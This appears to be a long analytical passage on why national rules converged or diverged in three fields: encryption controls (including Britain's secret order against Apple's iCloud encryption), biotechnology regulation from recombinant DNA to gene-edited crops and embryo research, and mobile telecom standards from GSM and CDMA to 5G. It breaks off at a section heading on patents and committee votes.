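In October 1999, as democracies were loosening their rules, China's State Council declared commercial encryption technology a state secret. People and companies could use only products that the regulator had approved, and nobody could sell foreign ones without permission. Foreign firms protested, and in March 2000 officials explained that the rules applied only to products whose core function was encryption, which exempted ordinary phones and web browsers.

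China loosened its encryption controls further with its Cryptography Law, passed in October 2019 and in force since January 2020. The law makes testing voluntary for most commercial products, removes import licensing for consumer goods and promises foreign firms equal treatment. Products for critical infrastructure still need certification, and some need a national security review. But a 2015 counter-terrorism law obliges telecom and internet companies to help the security agencies decrypt data. A Chinese official defended this requirement by saying other major countries did much the same.

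Russia has banned unlicensed encryption since a presidential decree of April 1995. A 2016 law also requires messaging services to give the security service, the FSB, whatever it needs to decode users' messages. Telegram refused, and Russia tried to block it from April 2018 to June 2020, without much success. In February 2024, after Russia had left its jurisdiction, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that forcing a service to weaken end-to-end encryption for all its users was disproportionate.

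China and the democracies thus moved closer on trade in encryption products but not on safeguards, since no independent court in China can refuse a decryption demand as the European court did.

### Why the democracies gave way

Technical failure alone explains little about why the controls fell. Blaze exposed Clipper's flaw in 1994, but France adopted escrow in 1996 and Washington promoted it until 1998. A broader technical argument influenced the debate in Europe. In October 1997 the European Commission warned that any escrow scheme adds new ways to break into a system and that criminals could easily get around it.

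The timing also offers little evidence that the courts played a part. The Bernstein ruling came four months after France's reversal and the first large relaxation of American controls. It may have pushed the American government to settle the matter in January 2000, but it can't explain the decisions made in Paris, Brussels or Taipei.

Commercial competition fits the timing and order of events. The United States relaxed controls on strong encryption first for banks, insurers, health companies and online merchants, which needed secure transactions, and later for everyone else. Governments that rejected controls usually cited electronic commerce as a reason, along with privacy and economic espionage. This evidence is weaker because it comes largely from campaigners' summaries of what governments said about themselves. Commerce also wasn't the only factor. EPIC noted that governments were giving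 police and intelligence agencies larger budgets and new powers to hack computers, which made escrow easier to give up.

This pressure was weaker in the autocracies. Russia and China had no large encryption export industry losing sales, and import licensing protected domestic suppliers. Security agencies faced no independent courts and little organised opposition. The controls were also less of a burden than they might have been, because officials often didn't enforce them. China went on to build one of the world's largest online retail markets without giving up state access, although Madsen and Banisar had expected electronic commerce to isolate the restrictive states and make their policies hard to sustain.

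### Demands for access after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden copied from the NSA. The documents described how the agency collected data from the largest American internet companies. Reports that September described how it also worked to weaken commercial encryption products and standards. American firms now had to reassure foreign customers. In 2014 Apple started encrypting iPhones in a way that even Apple could not undo, and in April 2016 WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption for more than a billion users. Competition had again spread strong encryption, and police forces complained that they were losing evidence they used to get with a warrant.

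Britain responded first among the democracies. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) reports that lawsuits following the disclosures led the government to admit to powers it had kept secret, which led to the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Act set out surveillance powers openly in law and added approval by senior judges. It also lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which obliges the company to maintain the ability to carry out warrants. This can include removing encryption that the company itself applied, but the notice doesn't authorise surveillance. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to a tribunal, but may not reveal that the notice exists.

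Australia passed a similar law in December 2018 and used the same name for its strongest order. It added a ban on orders that would require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into its products. Canada's government proposed comparable secret orders in June 2025, with an exception for "systemic vulnerability". That October it moved its border measures into a separate bill, which left the orders out. Britain, Australia and Canada have the close ties that favour policy diffusion, including decades of intelligence sharing.

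In the United States, a 2020 Senate bill to require decryption under warrant did not advance. The STOP CSAM Act, which a Senate committee approved in June 2025, is less direct. It would let victims of child abuse sue platforms that help spread images of the abuse. Critics fear that the risk of lawsuits would discourage companies from using end-to-end encryption.

The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 also concerned child abuse, but relied on scanning. It would have let a court or independent authority order a messaging service to search for abuse images and for adults soliciting children. A service with end-to-end encryption can't search messages on its own servers, so software on each phone would have to check them before encrypting them. If people sent a billion photos a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 100,000, there would be 10,000 false alarms a day. The European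 Parliament voted in November 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. Member governments argued until November 2025, when they agreed on a version without compulsory scanning.

### The Apple order

Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. It keeps the encryption keys for most stored data on users' devices, so Apple can't read the data even when it receives a lawful request. On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple in January to provide access to such data anywhere in the world. No official source has confirmed the January date. Later in February Apple withdrew the setting for new users in Britain, though people who had already turned it on could keep it. The Record quotes Apple as saying it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would.

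Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), published on 7 April. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought their own claim.

The strongest pressure on Britain came from its closest ally, the United States. President Trump compared the demand to something one hears about with China (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. But the Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The new order reportedly covered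 only "British users", and it is not publicly known whether that means citizens, residents or anyone in the country (Privacy International, *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*). British officials told the newspaper that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw the order. American pressure seems to have protected Americans' data but left Britain's power to issue such orders in place.

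That October the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The Home Office still refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. Britain's information regulator had upheld that refusal in February 2026, when it ruled on a freedom of information request in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

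The tribunal took a different view on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a notice. Judges in such cases normally accept the government's assessment of a threat to national security, but *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) explains why they didn't here. The Home Office said it had investigated press reports quoting government sources and had found no leaker, but gave no details. It also produced no assessment that the disclosures of April 2025 had done any harm. The judges concluded that ministers, senior officials or advisers had authorised the briefings, according to *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two members of Congress also told the tribunal in a letter that the British government had even let Apple brief the US vice president (quoted in Investigatory Powers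 Tribunal, 2026).

Keenan and Basri believe that no court had ever publicly confirmed the existence of a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The contents of the notice remain secret, and the tribunal has not yet decided whether it is lawful. Still, Apple could sue a minister and publicly win on one point, which Telegram could not realistically expect in Moscow. The safeguard was slow, taking 21 months to establish a fact that most interested people already knew.

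### Can a company open a door only for the police?

Security engineers argue that a system can't reliably give governments access while keeping everyone else out. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by fifteen specialists including Blaze, gives several reasons. Modern messaging systems delete each key soon after use so that a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages, but guaranteed access would require someone to keep the keys. Any store of keys would attract the most capable hackers. Adding an access mechanism would also make systems more complicated and therefore harder to secure. And a company that built access for one government would find it hard to refuse the next.

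The best example engineers have for this objection is a breach that US officials disclosed in 2024, in which Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies and reached systems built for wiretaps. People often cite the Clipper flaw, but it is poor evidence because it let users hide from the government and didn't let outsiders read anyone's messages.

The British government replies that a judge can authorise the police to enter a criminal's home or open a parcel, and that the same should be true online. A spokesperson told Martin that officials never have direct access to a company's systems and that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help. In 2018, two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had proposed that a messaging service could silently add an investigator to a conversation, which would leave the encryption intact. Engineers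 answered that the service would then have to deceive users about who was in the conversation, and that users could no longer trust it to tell them.

The government's reply is stronger for iCloud than for messaging. Apple already holds the keys to much of the data that customers store under the standard settings, and it hands over data when the law requires it. So it already runs the kind of system the engineers warn about, and the dispute is over whether customers may opt out of it. Apple's second ground of challenge concerns a similar question, whether ministers can use these notices to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The judges expect to hear the case in the first half of 2027 and can decide that point entirely in public.

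## Why did biotechnology rules converge on some questions and diverge on others?

The encryption disputes were mainly about who may read a message. Biotechnology has raised several questions, and the same governments have answered some of them alike and others very differently. In the 1970s, American and European laboratories adopted similar safety rules within a few years of the first gene-splicing experiments. In the 1990s, the United States and Europe split over genetically modified (GM) crops, and they have never settled that dispute, though they have since moved closer on gene-edited crops. The United States, Europe and China all keep doctors from creating gene-edited babies.

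### Containing recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to cut open a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, insert a gene from another species and put the loop back. The bacterium then copied the foreign gene each time it divided. Talbot notes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the added gene made up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA. Researchers still worried that a gene from a tumour virus, for example, might make a common gut bacterium cause a new disease.

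In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. The following February, about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. Nobody could measure the danger without doing some of the experiments, as *Trust in Science* explains, so the participants settled on containment. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out four levels of containment for different levels of estimated risk, and hoped that all countries would match containment to risk in the same way.

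The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that also had four levels.

| Asilomar, 1975 | NIH, 1976 | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | P1 | Those of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory |
| Low risk | P2 | Safety cabinets for work likely to create a spray of droplets |
| Moderate risk | P3 | Air flows into the laboratory, so that germs don't drift out |
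| High risk | P4 | Air locks, showers and sealed cabinets |

Both documents also relied on biological containment, the use of weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The American guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

Britain published its own code that summer, which required stricter physical precautions than the American code but gave less detail on biological ones. It also left more to case-by-case judgement by a national body, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, whose members included representatives of laboratory workers and the public. Smaller European countries had to choose between the two models. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists, compared the codes for these countries and left the choice to each.

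The two systems had different legal foundations. British experiments came under workplace safety law, while the American guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none, so compliance was voluntary for American companies.

### Why both sides relaxed the rules

Scientists on both sides of the Atlantic cited the other side's progress to argue for looser rules at home. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) trace this through EMBO's archives in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. In February 1976, an EMBO committee member wrote to the NIH that the evidence did not justify "any further tightening" of its draft rules. EMBO's executive secretary, John Tooze, told an NIH hearing in December 1977 that Europeans were already doing work that American rules still held up. French officials, for instance, had approved a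 virus experiment at containment level P3 that the Americans allowed only at the stricter P4.

The NIH and EMBO held a joint workshop the next month, and its proposals to relax the rules for most viruses went into the revised American guidelines of December 1978 with few changes. EMBO then told European governments that keeping stricter rules would put their biologists "at a disadvantage".

This resembles a race to the bottom, except that the competition was for scientific discoveries rather than investment. But the race did little harm if the strict rules guarded against only a very small risk, and evidence was growing that the risk was small. Experts who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that the bacterial strain normally used in laboratories was harmless and that adding DNA could not make it cause disease.

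In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, an essay first published in 1996, Wright (2016) argues that interests settled the matter and that scientists had not resolved the technical problems. The timing partly supports this view. EMBO asked for much looser rules in November 1977, while it was still preparing its own experiment on whether recombinant molecules carrying a mouse virus could infect cells. The results, available by early 1980, were reassuring, as none of the molecules was as infective as the virus's own DNA. By 1983, Talbot could report that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant molecules without any demonstrated hazard. Competition probably sped up a change that the evidence would have justified a few years later.

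The United States relaxed its containment rules while increasing public oversight. The 1978 revision lowered the containment level for almost all experiments and exempted some altogether. The Office of Technology Assessment's *History of the Recombinant DNA Debate* records that the revision also required a fifth of each local safety committee's members to come from outside the institution and opened most committee records to the public. Further relaxations followed every few months.

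Britain relaxed its code too, and in 1984 it replaced its advisory group with a committee under the workplace safety authorities. A minister explained that the hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared" (Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*). UNIDO's *An International Approach to Biotechnology Safety* notes that many other countries had adopted guidelines similar to the American ones. A few hundred scientists who knew one another had steered most of this convergence, but they no longer controlled the debate once the technology reached farms and supermarkets.

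### The split over GM crops

In 1986 the Reagan administration decided that existing agencies would regulate genetic engineering under existing laws. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would treat food from GM crops like any other food unless its composition differed significantly. This followed the principle, still defended by the libertarian Cato Institute, that a plant's risk depends on its characteristics and not on how it was made.

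A European directive of April 1990 took the opposite approach. Suppose two maize plants survive the same weedkiller. A breeder produced the first by treating seeds with a chemical that causes random mutations, and the second by inserting a bacterial gene. Under the directive, only the second plant needed a risk assessment and approval before sale. The United States did not apply its own principle consistently, because the Department of Agriculture decided which plants to review largely by checking whether their makers had used DNA from a plant pest.

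At first, these different laws produced fairly similar results. The EU had authorised 18 GM products by October 1998, but it then approved no more until May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The EU adopted such rules in 2003, including a label for any food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient is GM.

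By 2019 American farmers were planting 71.5 million hectares of GM crops, while farmers in the EU planted about 112,000. Nearly all of the EU crop was one type of insect-resistant maize, grown mostly in Spain.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. In a report published in September 2006, a WTO panel found that the EU had caused undue delay, both through its general freeze on approvals and in its handling of 24 individual applications. The panel also found that nine bans by individual member states lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval for it.

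The ruling changed little on European farms. The freeze had already ended, and the EU could comply by processing applications. Since 2004 it has approved dozens of GM crops for import but only one new crop for planting, a starch potato, in 2010. The company withdrew the potato two years later, and a court then annulled the approval. In 2015 the EU let its members ban cultivation without proving a risk, and within months 17 of them did so across their whole territory.

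Trade did affect the EU's rules on imports. European livestock farmers depend on soya from the Americas, most of which is GM, and an import ban would have raised their costs immediately. The EU therefore continued to allow GM imports for animal feed while keeping the same kinds of plants out of its own fields.

### Food scares, failed talks or opposed powers?

The political scientist David Vogel argues in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that Europe became stricter than the United States on many risks after about 1990. He attributes this to public alarm, the preferences of the politicians in power and the growing use of the precautionary principle. Food scares caused much of the alarm. In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people, after years of telling the public that beef was safe. The first large shipments of American GM soya reached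 Europe that autumn.

The timing supports Vogel's explanation of the freeze, since the EU was approving crops before the scare and stopped afterwards under the same law. The scare does not explain the law itself, which dates from 1990. Britain also does not fit the explanation neatly, because it had by far the worst outbreak but its government did not join the five that blocked approvals. Several British supermarkets did respond to the alarm by removing GM ingredients from their own brands in 1999.

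In *When Cooperation Fails* (2009), Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer ask why years of talks didn't narrow the gap between the United States and the EU. The two sides had several places to negotiate, and each preferred the one that favoured it. The United States went to the WTO, whose rules require scientific evidence of risk. The EU promoted the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty of January 2000 that lets a country refuse GM imports when the science is uncertain. The United States never joined it. Regulators on both sides had also built careers and procedures around their own systems. Their account explains well why the dispute lasted, but it explains much less of why the two sides wanted different things in the first place.

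Drezner's theory of rival standards fits the stalemate and the two competing sets of international rules. Its account of adjustment costs also fits GM crops. American farmers could not easily give up seeds they had adopted on most of their maize and soya land, while many European farmers had never planted any and feared the competition. But the theory also implies that other countries would side with one power or the other, and several didn't.

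Vogel best explains how the split began, while Pollack and Shaffer, along with Drezner, explain why it persisted. None of them argues that competition had the effect the convergence hypothesis predicts. The gap in cultivation widened even though billions of dollars of farm trade were at stake.

### Countries between the two markets

Developing countries often sold food to Europe while buying seeds, grain or technology from the United States. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused American food aid containing GM maize. Its government cited health, but it also feared that farmers would plant the grain and Zambia would then lose exports to Europe. Argentina grew GM soya on a huge scale, but for years it held back new GM crops that the EU had not yet approved.

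Robert Falkner and Aarti Gupta compared Mexico, China and South Africa to see whether such pressure had pushed them to adopt one power's model. All three combined elements of both. China was growing GM cotton by 1997, but it held back GM rice and in 2001 introduced labelling and import certificates, which annoyed American exporters. South Africa approved GM maize, soya and cotton and also joined the Cartagena Protocol. Mexico stopped trial plantings of GM maize in 1998 to protect its native varieties, but kept importing American maize. Falkner and Gupta concluded that the conflict between the two powers had given these countries more room to choose. But these were three of the largest and most capable countries in the developing world, and a poorer state that depended on one export market may have had less freedom.

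Europe's rules affected American business too. American officials estimated that the country's maize farmers were losing about $300 million a year in exports to Europe. In 2004 the seed company Monsanto shelved a GM wheat that was close to approval, largely because buyers in Europe and Japan had warned that they might stop buying American wheat. Here the Brussels effect changed a company's conduct and kept a crop off American fields without any change in American law. Congress did pass a law in 2016 requiring companies to disclose GM ingredients in food, but a Vermont labelling law prompted it more than anything in Europe. The federal law tolerates up to 5% accidental GM content in an ingredient, compared with 0.9% in Europe.

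### The new rules for gene-edited crops

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen point, and its best-known tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. An editor can switch off one of a plant's own genes without leaving DNA from another species behind, so the edited plant may be identical to one a breeder could have found by chance. This was a particular difficulty for European law. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants were GM organisms and needed full approval.

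Other governments were already regulating gene-edited crops less strictly. In 2016 the US Department of Agriculture told a Pennsylvania scientist that a mushroom edited to brown more slowly did not need its review. The main rules have since changed in all four jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction | Main change | How a simple edit without foreign DNA reaches farmers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Exemptions adopted in 2020, struck down in December 2024 | Older rules apply, which mainly catch plants made with DNA from plant pests |
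| China | Guidelines of January 2022 | The state must issue a safety certificate, but requires fewer field trials |
| England | Act of March 2023, in use for plants since November 2025 | A minister confirms that the plant is "precision bred"; food from it needs a separate authorisation |
| European Union | Regulation of June 2026, most of which applies from July 2028 | A national authority verifies the plant's status, and the law then treats it as conventional |

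A court in California struck down the American exemptions for edited plants because it found that the Department of Agriculture had not properly justified them. Farming and environmental groups brought the case, which shows that domestic litigation can move a regime away from its rivals even as those rivals move toward it. In practice, many edited plants still avoid review under the older American rules.

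The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories. NGT-1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. All other edited plants are NGT-2 and stay under the GM rules, which require a risk assessment and authorisation. A plant's category depends on its final genetic make-up rather than how it was made, which is close to the principle that Washington adopted in 1986. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* (2026) notes that the regulation also applies to imports, so American and Chinese seed companies will be able to use the easier NGT-1 route.

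Europe modified the foreign model it drew on. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, the two traits that made GM crops profitable in the Americas, can never count as NGT-1. Organic farmers may not use NGT-1 or NGT-2 plants, and member states may ban the cultivation of NGT-2 plants, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the EU still has no such pathway for edited farm animals or microbes. England's Act, by contrast, was written to cover animals eventually.

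### Did competition move Europe?

European legislators cited competitiveness as a reason for the EU's new rules on genomic techniques for plants. After the vote on 17 June 2026, Jessica Polfjärd, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the file, said that "we have chosen innovation, competitiveness, and food security" (Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*). Member governments had adopted the text in April. ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026) reported that their stated aims included less dependence on other countries and a level playing field for European firms. British ministers had also presented the English Act as a way to attract investment after Britain left the EU.

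Such statements show which arguments politicians expected to persuade people, and politicians rarely describe a law as bad for competitiveness. The order of events is better evidence. The United States, Argentina, Brazil, Japan, China and England had eased their treatment of edited crops before the EU did, and European breeders had complained since 2018 that the court ruling would drive research abroad.

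Competition can't be the whole explanation, because it was just as strong during the GM dispute, when Europe kept its strict rules. The EU also left its rules for older GM crops in place in 2026, even though those crops account for far more trade. The technology may have made the difference. Inspectors often can't distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one, which makes a strict rule hard to enforce against imports, and opponents could no longer object to foreign genes. Politics may also have mattered. *Review 606*, from GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM food, links the industry's recent success to Brexit and the rise of the far right.

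The new law was also easier to adopt than a reform of the old one would have been. The EU added a category for plants that hardly anyone in Europe was growing, so no existing business had to change its methods. Opponents focused on patents because they feared that a few large companies would end up owning common traits, and that dispute helped delay the law for years. Competition seems to have put the reform on the agenda, but the reform succeeded only where the old rule was easy to give up.

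### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Many countries adopted the same 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, although embryos have no export market comparable to that for maize. An American ethics board proposed in 1979 that scientists should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, and a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984. At about 14 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking the future axis of the body, and after that the embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock's committee wanted a limit that anyone could check by counting the days.

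Britain wrote the 14-day limit on growing human embryos for research into law in 1990, made breaking it punishable by prison, and set up a licensing authority to supervise research. China put the same limit into ethical guidelines in 2003. The United States has no federal law setting the limit. Congress has refused since 1996 to fund research that destroys embryos, but privately funded scientists have followed the limit as a professional norm. Germany forbids such research altogether. The countries that permit the research have therefore converged much more on the time limit than on who enforces it or the penalty for breaking it.

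Scientists and ethicists spread the 14-day limit on embryo research through committees and guidelines, a form of policy diffusion that owed little to rivalry. The limit was also easy to accept, since for decades no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for much more than a week. That changed in 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Once the limit constrained research, the consensus behind it soon began to weaken. In 2021 the main international society of stem cell researchers dropped its blanket ban on going further and proposed case-by-case review. In 2024 Britain's licensing authority recommended a new limit of 28 days.

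### China after He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Such changes can pass to a person's descendants. Doctors had safer ways to protect the children from infection, and his data suggested that the edits had not worked as planned.

In 2003, China's health ministry barred fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, but the rule carried only weak penalties and nobody stopped He Jiankui from doing it. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned his work within a day of the news and warned of the damage to the reputation of Chinese research. Embryo editing was not itself a crime, so prosecutors charged He with practising medicine illegally, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

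China's government then created one. A new civil code, passed in 2020, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect the law and ethics. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, punishes implanting an edited or cloned embryo with up to seven years in prison. In 2024 new guidelines repeated the ban on clinical use while allowing basic research. China's law now resembles Britain's, which also makes implanting an edited embryo a crime. The United States relies on a clause that Congress has renewed each year since 2015, which prevents regulators from considering an application.

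The scandal led to convergence in about two years, which years of trade disputes had not done for GM crops. Competition would, if anything, have favored looser rules, since a permissive country could have attracted researchers and paying patients. But convergence was easier in this case. China already shared the goal and had a rule on paper, so its legislators only had to add penalties, and no farmers, exporters or established companies stood to lose. China may also have had motives other than reputation. In 2019 its government also tightened control over foreign access to Chinese genetic data, more because of security and commercial rivalry than ethics.

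Scandals can make countries' rules more alike or less alike. Mad cow disease frightened Europeans but not most Americans, so it widened the gap over GM food. He Jiankui's experiment embarrassed China in front of scientists worldwide, who largely agreed on what he had done wrong. That agreement may not last if embryo editing becomes safer. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, an American start-up working on embryo editing, had looked into places where the practice might be legal, including the United Arab Emirates. A government that welcomed such a company would introduce competition for investment, which this field has so far lacked.

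## Why did telecom standards merge while rivalry over networks grew?

A phone works abroad only if it follows the specifications of the networks there, whereas an American farmer can grow GM maize whatever seed a French farmer plants. Mobile networks went from many incompatible designs in the 1980s to a single one for 5G. Yet since 2018, many of the states that share that design have been shutting one another's suppliers out of their networks.

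A telecom standard specifies which frequencies phones and networks use, how phones share them, which signal pattern carries each bit, and how a moving phone switches from one mast to the next. It doesn't determine who may build or run the network.

Network effects favour a common mobile standard mostly because spreading fixed costs over more phones makes each one cheaper. If a chip costs $1 billion to design, the design adds $10 to the price of each phone when manufacturers sell 100 million phones, and $1 when they sell a billion. Travellers also gain, since their phones work on more networks. A common standard matters less for calls, because gateways can connect networks that use different standards. Splitting a mobile standard therefore does less harm than splitting the internet's protocols would, and states have tried it more often.

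### A game with two equilibria

Suppose states A and B have each developed a standard. A state earns 10 if both use its own standard, because its firms hold the patents and already make the equipment. It earns 7 if both use the other's standard, and 4 if they use different standards. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's standard | 10, 7 | 4, 4 |
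| A uses B's standard | 4, 4 | 7, 10 |

If both states use A's standard, leaving it would reduce B's payoff from 7 to 4 and A's from 10 to 4. If both use B's standard, the payoffs are reversed. Both outcomes are equilibria because neither state gains by changing its choice alone. Both states want to use the same standard, but each prefers its own.

The two states may still fail to match if they have to choose without talking. The game has a third equilibrium, in which each state insists on its own standard with probability two-thirds. They then choose different standards five times in nine and earn 6 on average, less than the 7 that either would get by agreeing to the other's standard. A committee where they can bargain therefore benefits even the state that gives up its own standard.

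Now suppose a state gets a bonus, such as better security or lower royalties, for using its own standard. If its rival won't switch, the state earns 7 by adopting the rival's standard and 4 plus the bonus by using its own, so splitting becomes rational when the bonus exceeds 3. If both states have a bonus of 4, each uses its own standard and earns 8.

That outcome wastes money, because with the same bonus, sharing A's standard would give A 14 and B 7, a total of 21 instead of 16. A could pay B 3 to join, and both would still do better than by splitting. Splitting gives the larger total only when the bonus exceeds 9. Engineers can also merge the two designs so that each state's firms own some of the patents. If a merged standard gave each state 8.5, neither would leave for a bonus below 4.5.

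### GSM against CDMA

| Generation | First commercial service | Main standards |
|---|---|---|
| 1G | 1979 | AMPS, NMT and several others |
| 2G | 1991 | GSM, CDMA, D-AMPS and a Japanese system |
| 3G | 2001 | WCDMA, CDMA2000, TD-SCDMA |
| 4G | 2009 | LTE, with WiMAX as a short-lived rival |
| 5G | 2019 | One 3GPP standard |

In the 1980s a European car phone often stopped working at the border. Operators from thirteen countries agreed in 1987 to build networks to a common digital standard, GSM, and the European Community reserved frequencies for it. North American governments let each operator choose its own standard. *Standards in wireless telephone networks*, by Gandal, Salant and Waverman, traces this contrast through the next two generations of networks. Some American operators chose GSM and others chose CDMA, which the Californian company Qualcomm had developed. GSM gives each call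 its own time slots on a channel. In CDMA, many phones transmit on the same channel at once, and the base station uses a separate code to pick out each one.

By early 2004, GSM had about a billion customers, roughly 70% of the world total, while CDMA had less than a fifth. At the end of 2000, Britain had about 73 mobile subscriptions per 100 people and the United States about 39. The common standard was only part of the reason for this gap. Americans also usually paid to receive mobile calls as well as to make them, and their landlines were cheap.

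One large benefit of the American approach was that it let Qualcomm prove CDMA in working networks. Europe's own 3G standard, WCDMA, then used the same basic technique. If Washington had imposed GSM, engineers might have taken much longer to find out how well CDMA worked.

Europe and Japan hoped that 3G would have a single design on one worldwide band, but the plan failed, according to *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015). The ITU's *World Telecommunication Day 1999* (1999) describes three industry alliances, one for each of the main 2G technologies, competing to shape the new standard. The American government also complained that European policy would shut out Qualcomm's technology. In 2000 the ITU approved several incompatible designs. The dispute was between allies, so good political relations were not enough to produce a common standard.

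### China's own standards

The designs the ITU approved included TD-SCDMA, which the Chinese state company Datang had developed with Siemens of Germany. It switched rapidly between sending and receiving on one channel, while its rivals used a separate channel for each direction. China wanted to pay foreign firms less in royalties and to build up its own companies.

China issued 3G licences only in January 2009, more than seven years after Japan's first 3G service, and gave each of its three operators a different standard. The research firm GSMA Intelligence expected the operators to spend about $41 billion on the new networks in two years. China Mobile, the world's largest operator, had to use TD-SCDMA. Weinland notes in an article on the later 4G launch that the company struggled to supply customers with suitable phones. By July 2011, only 6% of China Mobile's customers had moved to 3G,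 compared with 14% at China Unicom, which used WCDMA, and 21% at China Telecom, which used CDMA2000.

Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) put the cost of the TD-SCDMA network at more than 188 billion yuan, and the total with phones and marketing at about 200 billion yuan, or some $32 billion according to RCR Wireless News' *RIP*. After five years, China Mobile was already starting to phase the network out. A specialist at Stanford University had told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that officials were "now realizing the cost of that mistake". Chinese engineers still gained experience that they used in the next generation.

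China gave up sooner on WAPI, its own security standard for local wireless networks. In 2003 it announced that all wireless network equipment sold in China would have to use WAPI, not just the security built into Wi-Fi. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with designated Chinese firms, because only those firms had the details of the cipher. Under American pressure, China moved the deadline from December 2003 to June 2004. The Register (2004) reported that China dropped the requirement in April 2004, after a day of trade talks. USTR, the American trade office, recorded that China had suspended the mandate indefinitely and promised to revise the standard with comments from Chinese and foreign firms.

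China then tried to make WAPI an international standard. Its delegates walked out of a meeting in Germany in early 2005 and accused the International Organization for Standardization of favouring the American-backed rival, according to EE Times. The organisation's members voted for that rival in 2006. From 2009 China approved Wi-Fi phones if they also supported WAPI, so manufacturers added a second system that few people used. Adding it was cheap enough for firms to accept, and phones made for China still worked everywhere else.

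### How 4G and 5G came together

By 2007 the CDMA camp was losing its largest members. Verizon, the biggest American CDMA operator, announced that November that it would use LTE, the 4G standard from the GSM side. A year later Qualcomm stopped work on its own 4G design. CDMA's operators could see that phones and equipment would be cheaper on a standard most of the world would adopt.

LTE also accommodated China by including TD-LTE, a mode that uses a single channel and switches its direction, alongside a mode for paired channels. The two modes share most of their technology, so one chip can handle both. This gave foreign firms a reason to work on TD-LTE, and 3G4G Blog's *Softbank and Ericsson for TD-LTE as well* (2010) describes an agreement between Datang and Sweden's Ericsson to develop equipment. China Mobile had about 90 million 4G customers within a year or so of getting its licence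 in December 2013. China's earlier standard, TD-SCDMA, had only 38 million after two and a half years.

3GPP, the body that wrote LTE, is a partnership of seven standards organisations from China, Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. It completed the first full 5G specifications in June 2018. India won ITU recognition for its own variant, 5Gi, but 3GPP absorbed the main changes in 2022 and Indian operators built the common version. Ericsson estimates that 5G had about 2.9 billion subscriptions at the end of 2025, a third of the mobile total. More than a billion of them were in China.

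### Patents and committee votes

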